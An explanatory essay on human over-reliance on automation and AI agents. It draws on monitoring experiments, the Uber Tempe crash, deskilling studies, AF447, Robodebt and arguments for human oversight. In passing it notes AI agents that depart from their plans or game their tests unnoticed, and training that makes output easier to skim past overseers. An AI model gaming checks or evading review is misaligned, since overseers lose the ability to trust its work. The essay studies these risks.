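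This calculation counts rejecting a correct output as an error and assumes that rejecting a wrong one leads to the right decision. If every rejected claim instead goes to a colleague who always decides correctly, the 19 mistaken rejections only take extra time, and accuracy rises to 95.5%.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. The reviewer catches 5 wrong outputs but mistakenly rejects 19 correct ones, which is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a mistaken rejection. That is likely when an agent is about to delete live data, but probably not when it suggests a spelling. If the system improves to 99% accuracy and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, the reviewer catches one error for about every 20 mistaken rejections, so the review is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 20 times as much harm.

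The overall acceptance rate would not show any of this. The reviewer accepts 97.6% of the outputs and a perfect reviewer would accept 95%, so a manager who saw only those figures might think both were doing well.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that use a person's first answer. The switch fraction is how often people change that answer to adopt the AI's advice. The weight of advice is how far they move towards it. Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. These measures help separate people the advice misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. A high value is a problem only when the advice was wrong, so researchers need to calculate each measure separately for correct and incorrect advice.

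Over-reliance is hardest to measure where failures are rare. Even with 50 wrong outputs, an observed rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%. If the system failed once in 1,000 cases, collecting 50 wrong outputs would take about 50,000 reviews. Experimenters avoid this by planting errors, but their participants then see more failures than users of a very reliable system would, and may therefore watch more closely.

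### Experiments in simulated cockpits

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

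After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the varying one. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This suggests that the problem was how people divided their attention between tasks.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the flight and recommended actions. They report that people without a computer did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) says the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help.

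Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller results for what appears to be the same experiment. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Of 100 events that needed a response, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate.

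Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid nevertheless improved the overall score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the others on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. The claim that people did better without the aid therefore holds for the events where it failed but not for the whole task. If each error on those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on the other 88, the aid would have done more harm than good.

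Excessive trust doesn't explain these results well. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong directions. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a review of later research, similarly notes that features of a task can change how much people rely on AI without changing how much they say they trust it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often people accept an AI's output.

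### Experiments with current AI

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could answer a question or decline to. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated their willingness to decline, even though the advice was usually wrong. Without money at stake, people with AI were much more confident and much less accurate than people without it. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given on their own. Small payments for accuracy reduced the effect, but much of it remained.

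These experiments show how people treat wrong advice, but the systems they tested were usually wrong, unlike most products people choose to use. The experiments show little about how often people reject correct advice, or whether the same participants would have done better with a system that was right 95% of the time.

Other experiments found no overall harm. *The Decision to Verify* cites two from 2025, by Liang and colleagues and by Kaiser and colleagues, in which people were about equally accurate on average with a language model and with web search. But it points out that average accuracy doesn't capture the risk of over-reliance. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and its users get 95% of those right but only 30% of the ones the model gets wrong. Their average is 88.5%. People using web search could have the same average by getting 88.5% of both kinds right.

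*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another study, of how people behave when they over-rely on a language model. It logged 77 participants as they solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model that researchers had seeded with plausible false information. Participants who relied on it heavily often copied whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task first. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. Those who hesitated had presumably noticed something odd, so a general warning that the model can be wrong might not have helped them much.

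### Why people stop checking

Rare failures give people little reason to keep checking and little practice at recognising a problem. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 61% chance of working perfectly for the first 500. If it does, the user has put a lot of effort into checks that found nothing. Varying reliability may have helped the participants in the 1993 experiment because the bad periods reminded them to check.

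Users of autonomous agents normally divide their attention, because people often delegate a task so that they can do something else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. The good results of participants who only had to monitor are therefore a poor guide to how well people will supervise an agent at work.

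Fluent output can hide errors because people judge an answer partly by how well it is written. A badly informed person often hesitates or writes vaguely, but a language model can write false statements as confidently as true ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. The experiments on saying "I don't know" fit this explanation but don't prove it. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers in fluent and clumsy wording and compare how many they accept.

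Explanations can increase over-reliance. *Is That Clear?* reports that they can make people accept more of a system's recommendations, both right and wrong, without improving the result that the person and system achieve together.

Time pressure limits checking even for people who want to be careful. If an agent takes 100 actions an hour and checking each one properly takes two minutes, a person can check only 30 of them. The rest get a glance or nothing, which is one reason approval prompts lose their value. Mitchell and colleagues describe how experienced developers save time by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. As a result, they miss cases where the agent departs from its plan or games the tests.

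### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and its video of the operator.

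The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

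The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 60 feet. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to step in, but the car gave her no alert when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

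The operator had put her phone low in the centre console before the trip, and her account was streaming a television show throughout. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Just before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds, then looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

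Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber's radars worked on the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes were not able to prioritize commands from two systems. In Volvo's simulations, the standard braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research group, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the accident, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's systems on, so it could probably have done this from the start.

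Until autumn 2017, Uber had two operators in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator with a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, although they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the year before the accident. Parasuraman and Riley call automating a job without enough regard for the people left in it "automation abuse", and the term fits Uber's decisions well.

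Rare failures and divided attention help explain the operator's behaviour. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB notes that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, and it calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Smooth driving may also have reassured her, as fluent text reassures a reader, though nobody tested this. Time pressure mattered only at the end, when she looked up one second before the crash.

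She may also have simply neglected her job, since she set up the phone before the drive began. Comparing how often she looked down when she drove by hand and when the car drove itself would help to distinguish neglect from over-reliance. If she looked down just as often while steering, automation had little to do with it. The 18 other violations suggest that the problem went beyond one person, but they don't show whether automation caused it.

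Uber relied too much on its operator, whatever the reason for her inattention. The company designed its software to hold back from braking on the assumption that she would act, even though research had consistently found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

### When watching less makes sense

Low levels of monitoring can be rational, because failures can be rare and checking takes attention. Suppose a system fails with probability *p*, a check catches the failure with probability *d*, and the failure would do harm *L*. A check that takes effort *c* is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents on average, *pdL*, is greater than *c*. If an assistant misfiles one document in 1,000 and correcting the mistake takes ten minutes, even a perfect check saves an average of 0.6 seconds per document. Spending a minute on each check would waste time, so leaving the documents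 unchecked is justified dependence rather than over-reliance.

The experiments partly support this view. *Is That Clear?* reports that people over-rely less when checking becomes more worthwhile, as they would if they were weighing the effort against the benefit. Skitka's students took part for course credit and had a joystick task that needed constant attention, so they may have followed wrong directions because it saved effort and they had little to lose. But a large effect remained in the 2026 experiments even when people could earn money by being accurate. Either the payments were too small to justify the effort, or people misjudged how much they needed to check. Raising the payments would help to show which.

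The argument works best when people know the failure rate for the case at hand. An average can mislead them if failures cluster in certain situations. For example, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks overall may fail once in ten on tasks with an unfamiliar database. Someone who has learned from hundreds of easy tasks that checking is a waste of time may also skip it on the database tasks, where a check is worth 100 times as much even if a failure does no more harm.

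It also matters who a failure harms. Watching the road in Tempe would have taken effort from the operator, while most of the danger fell on other people. If an attentive operator would prevent one death in 50,000 laps, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, her attention was worth $200 a lap. A single accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even if the true rate was ten times lower, her attention would have been worth $20 for a lap of about 24 minutes, probably more than Uber was paying her for that time.

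## What long reliance does to skills and institutions

People who hand a task to a machine stop practising it, and after a while they may no longer be able to do it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before software agents existed. She wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where computers did most of the controlling and people stood by to take over.

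### Bainbridge's argument

The core of the argument has three premises:

1. Automation takes over the routine work.
2. People keep a skill only by practising it.
3. People still have to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits, and those cases are rare and unusually hard.

It follows that people meet the hardest cases with the least practice.

Bainbridge writes that an experienced control room operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. He then can't easily tell whether the readings are swinging because of a fault in the plant or because of his own corrections. He also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

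The argument depends most on the empirical claim that skills need practice, because some skills fade much faster than others. Whether automation has taken over the routine work is also an empirical question, but usually an easy one to answer. The claim that people are left with the hard cases follows partly from how designers work, since they automate what they can specify and leave the rest to people. It can still be false for a particular machine, such as a plant that can shut itself down safely without anyone taking over.

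The conclusion also assumes that people get no practice elsewhere. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Automation can still make a system safer even if every premise is true. Suppose operators face 100 emergencies a year and mishandle 1% of them, causing one accident a year. If automation cuts the number of emergencies to 10 and the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 5%, they have one accident every two years. Automation would increase accidents only if lack of practice made operators more than ten times as likely to mishandle an emergency.

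Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack experience. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, but their successors would never have done so. Mitchell and colleagues have since applied her argument to people who supervise AI agents. Testing the argument requires evidence about whether experts lose skills and whether beginners fail to acquire them.

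### Do experienced doctors get worse?

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and after the centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on or off. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

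The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (795 examinations) to 22.4% (648 examinations). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can show that detection fell, but not that AI caused the fall. Establishing the cause would require knowing how the same doctors would have done over those months without the tool. A group of similar doctors who never received it would give the closest estimate, but the study had no such group.

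Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, at the same time as the centres introduced AI. The suspension freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the introduction to 1,382 after it, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each search took. The new patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture.

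Adenoma detection rates can change even without AI. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* summarises a cluster-randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for veterans. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted an AI tool and fell slightly at those that didn't. Without a comparison group, researchers would have attributed that fall to whatever had recently changed at those sites.

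Even if AI caused the Polish decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may instead have searched with less effort because they had become used to help. Romańczyk told Fortune that the results surprised him and that over-reliance may have been partly responsible (Rogelberg, 2025). Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking doctors to take special care on days without AI and checking whether detection recovers at once, which would show that they had kept the skill.

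The consequences for patients are also unclear. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), but they are too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable change. Replying to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and to other critics, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

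A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

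| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI tool was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure from Poland, 0.69, falls below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though the two studies counted different growths. But these doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

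The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and ordinary progress over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the tool is gone.

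That explanation doesn't fit a third study so well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors regularly used AI but also worked without it. Across 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline, though three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss here too. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, because all 19 doctors in that study were veterans.

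Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely so far, though it remains plausible that they try less hard on days without AI. A trial that randomly gave the tool to only some doctors, then tested both groups without it, would be much more convincing than any of these studies.

### Do beginners learn less?

In a randomised experiment on learning, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as run a timer while other functions work. Half of the programmers could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

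The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though both the paper and Anthropic's published account of the experiment call it a 17% reduction. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect on scores was large, but if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer with AI would still beat a randomly chosen one without it about 30% of the time.

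The biggest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Bainbridge had likewise argued that useful knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four programmers who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

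Because participants were randomly assigned, this experiment gives much stronger evidence than the Polish study that AI use was the cause. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had little reason to want this result. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. Participants were also told to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to copy answers. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, yet more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the experiment tested programmers of mixed experience learning one new tool.

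An older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no such harm. Beginners who had trained with a code generator did about as well as others on a test without it, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. They had also modified code by hand during training, so they kept practising part of the skill, which may explain why the results differ.

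There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. The researchers suggest that people who use AI to support their practice qualify for such contests, while people who use it to replace practice don't. Some people may also turn to AI because they have already stopped improving.

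*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Companies can observe millions of people using AI, but their data show how people apply skills they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper therefore does not claim that AI is eroding learning across society.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had blocked the plane's speed sensors at about 35,000 feet. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

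Until then the plane had been flying normally, and the crew mainly needed to keep its nose and engine power at suitable settings until the readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

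According to the BEA, neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Ordinary flights gave them little chance to learn, because airliners cruise on autopilot. Practice near the ground is only a partial substitute, since a plane reacts differently to the controls in thin air. The co-pilots had to take over suddenly in a situation they had never practised, and work out what was wrong while their own inputs were making it worse. Bainbridge had described a very similar problem.

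Lack of practice was only part of the cause. Other crews, who also rarely flew manually at high altitude, had lost their airspeed readings at cruising height and kept control. The plane's design also made the stall harder to recognise. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the system to treat as valid, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct response could seem to be causing the stall.

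The accident is also better evidence that pilots never learned a skill than that they lost one. Researchers could test how much practice would have helped by simulating the same failure, without warning, for crews with and without recent high-altitude training and comparing how many in each group recover.

### Robodebt

Institutions can also give up abilities they later need. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data often showed only income for a longer period, such as a year, so the scheme's software spread this income evenly over the fortnights.

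Averaging fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. If the rules reduce benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates a debt of A$5,850 (13 × A$450), although she owes nothing.

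Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of this work and sent letters asking recipients to explain the difference themselves. Those who didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, could receive a debt calculated by averaging. This shifted the burden of proof from the government to recipients. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

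The Federal Court judge who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. The settlement provided A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The institution could not simply return to the old checks, because staff had handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week. If a proper check takes four hours, the old workload needs about 40 full-time staff and the new one more than 2,000. An institution in this position has trouble handing the work back to people even if every former employee remembers how to do it.

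Robodebt is weaker evidence about gradual over-reliance, because officials had clear warnings. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging didn't comply with the law. From 2017, tribunals rejected debts based on it, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using it. The wish to save money explains this better than excessive trust in a computer. But automation let the department apply an unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people with hardly any staff looking at individual cases. Officials may also have taken payments as confirmation that the debts were correct, though many people pay a debt because they can't disprove it.

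### The calculator objection

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Many people do long division more slowly than their grandparents did, but calculators have made this a minor inconvenience. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar point about colonoscopy. When AI lets a doctor spend less effort scanning for polyps, the doctor may spend more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. They consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or misleading.

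The comparison with calculators holds when the tool is nearly always available, its errors are easy to see, and nobody has to take over at short notice. Calculators usually meet these conditions, since almost everyone has one on their phone, a mistyped digit often gives an absurd answer, and most sums can wait. People can safely lose the ability to do long division, but they still need to be able to estimate, because noticing an absurd answer requires a rough sense of the right one.

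The colonoscopy figures show why availability matters. Suppose an AI tool raises detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, as in the study of US veterans, and dependence on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, as the Polish study might suggest. Average detection then improves only if the tool is on for more than 60% of examinations. At 95%, the average gain is 3.5 points, and the loss of unaided skill looks like a reasonable price. (The two figures come from different studies and the second may not be an effect of AI at all, so this is only an illustration.)

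Robodebt does not meet the condition that errors be visible. Its arithmetic was correct, so rechecking it would have found nothing. The mistake was treating a person's average income as their real fortnightly income, and noticing it required looking at how that person had worked. A polyp that both the doctor and the AI miss is even harder to spot, because nothing on the screen shows that it was there. This is why Bainbridge argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

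Relying on an autopilot is different from relying on a calculator because a pilot may have to take over within seconds. Bainbridge thought people could manage a shutdown if they could safely take several minutes to work out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

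These conditions apply to particular skills rather than whole occupations. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because programmers can easily correct errors in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, with a web search or an AI query. Forgetting syntax is therefore like forgetting long division. Debugging is different because a program can run without reporting an error and still do the wrong thing. A programmer who has never learned to debug may have to start learning while customers wait for a fix.

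## The arguments for human oversight

People who supervise agents often check too little, and long reliance may leave them less able to take over. Laws and product designs still call for human supervision, and four arguments support it, based on agents' errors, gaps in people's instructions, the need for someone to answer for harm, and people's claim to run their own lives. Each supports a different kind of oversight, so an arrangement can satisfy one argument but not another.

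One example can test all four. Ruth is 84 and lives alone. A software assistant orders her groceries, books her appointments and reorders her medication, including warfarin. Too little warfarin can let a blood clot form, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. Her daughter Anna receives the assistant's approval prompts on her phone.

### Agents make errors

The argument from error has three premises:

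1. Agents sometimes take wrong actions.
2. Some wrong actions are irreversible.
3. A person overseeing the agent would catch enough of them in time.

It follows that a person should oversee the agent, at least where it could do something irreversible.

The first two premises need little defence. Ruth can return the wrong soap, but if the assistant orders tablets of twice the right strength and she takes them for a week, she can't reverse the bleeding they cause. Mitchell and colleagues add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release can't replace oversight during use, because agents work out their own steps and nobody can list every possible sequence in advance.

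It is much less certain that people would catch enough errors. Skitka's students, for example, followed most of their computer's wrong directions. People can also make things worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor had shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. A journalist who had covered the accident later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

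People have also stopped errors that could have been far worse. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how computers falsely indicated in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

Access to independent information probably explains much of the difference. The staff in 1980 could check one system against another. The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Anna needs independent information too. She can't notice that the strength is wrong if the prompt reads "Reorder Ruth's usual tablets?", but she probably can if it shows the order next to the doctor's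 prescription. The third premise is therefore true of some arrangements and false of others, and anyone who relies on it should have evidence that it holds for the arrangement in question.

Oversight may also get worse with use, through a possible feedback loop described by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. A tired overseer approves summaries because they read smoothly, and if developers count those approvals as successes, later versions will produce summaries that are even easier to skim. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this as a risk and don't measure it in any product. Researchers could test it directly by planting the same errors in summaries from successive versions of an agent and comparing how many errors people catch in each version's summaries.

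The paper also answers two objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. This reply is only partly convincing, because an approval prompt also gives Anna something to judge, and she could learn which orders need a closer look. But she can learn this only if she finds out about her mistakes, and a wrong dose can go unnoticed.

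The other objection is that better training will make oversight unnecessary. Supporters of oversight reply that nobody has demonstrated the necessary advances, and that training on people's ratings would still depend on the judgement of tired reviewers, which it was meant to replace. This reply seems right for any method that learns mainly from approvals, but it doesn't rule out methods that check results another way.

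### Instructions leave things out

Ruth asks the assistant to buy more green vegetables, and it orders kale and spinach every week. Both contain a lot of vitamin K, which weakens the effect of warfarin. The assistant did what she asked, but her request didn't mention that she takes warfarin.

The second argument generalises from cases like this. No request states everything a person needs, and needs change after the request. Only that person can settle some of the questions this leaves open, so an agent has to check with them from time to time.

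The vegetable example supports only the first step, since a pharmacist or an assistant with access to Ruth's prescriptions could also have spotted the problem. A better example of a question only Ruth can settle is whether to take a drug that lowers her risk of a stroke but makes her too dizzy for her daily walk. Her doctor can estimate the risk, but she has to decide how much the walk is worth to her.

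An obvious objection is that the assistant could learn what Ruth wants. After a year it might know that she likes morning appointments and hates the bus. This works well for choices that recur, but systems that learn by trial and error have to make errors in order to learn. Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap* describes an imaginary 90-floor office tower whose lifts learn to wait at floor 34 during a week-long conference there, then have to learn a new pattern when it ends. Ruth's assistant can learn her taste in biscuits this way, since a wrong packet does little harm, but it shouldn't experiment with her warfarin. Her past choices are also least useful just after a change such as a new diagnosis, when a wrong guess could do the most harm.

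An assistant could avoid experimenting on Ruth by learning from her conversations or from other patients, and its predictions might then be very good. But Ruth may not know whether she would give up her walk until she has thought about it. A prediction would then replace a decision she hasn't made yet, so this part of the argument holds no matter how well the assistant knows her past.

One objection to this conclusion is that constant questions defeat the purpose of delegation. Matthias makes a similar point about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. If Ruth's assistant makes 60 choices a week and she spends a minute on each, she loses an hour and might as well do the shopping herself.

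She could easily answer three questions a week, so the assistant should ask only when it is unsure and a wrong guess would matter. But it won't ask about problems it doesn't detect, such as the link between spinach and warfarin if it has no record of it. It should therefore also ask automatically in some cases, such as whenever a doctor changes a prescription or the assistant is about to change what Ruth regularly eats.

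### Someone must answer for harm

The argument from responsibility is the most common in law and philosophy:

1. When an agent harms somebody, someone should answer for it, by explaining what happened, paying for the damage or accepting blame.
2. A machine can't do this, so a person or an organisation has to.
3. People deserve blame only for what they could know about and control.
4. Oversight gives a person that knowledge and control.

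Matthias shows why the third premise causes problems when machines learn. With ordinary products, instructions for use divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the user. A user who burns down the house with a candle that works normally is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

This division breaks down as makers lose control of what they make. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes every instruction and can find the faulty one. In a neural network, the learned information is spread across many numbers that nobody can read directly. A system that keeps learning in use can change after its last test, and an autonomous agent may act where its maker can't observe it. The user can't predict its behaviour either. Matthias calls it a responsibility gap when nobody had enough control to deserve blame. He thinks society has to accept the gap or give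 up such machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

The gap seems narrower than this suggests. Matthias concedes that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. The same reasoning applies to the company behind Ruth's assistant. The company may be unable to predict a particular order, but it knows that it can't, and it connected the assistant to a pharmacy anyway. Compensating victims is also easier than assigning blame. Society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes, and the law can make a company pay without proof that it was at fault.

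The argument also fits today's agents imperfectly. The language model inside an agent usually stays the same between updates, even if the agent keeps notes about its user, so the maker can test the version it sells. The maker can't foresee every order, but it has more control than it would over a machine that rewrites itself in Ruth's kitchen.

Asking Anna to approve each order may only determine who gets the blame, without closing the gap. Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

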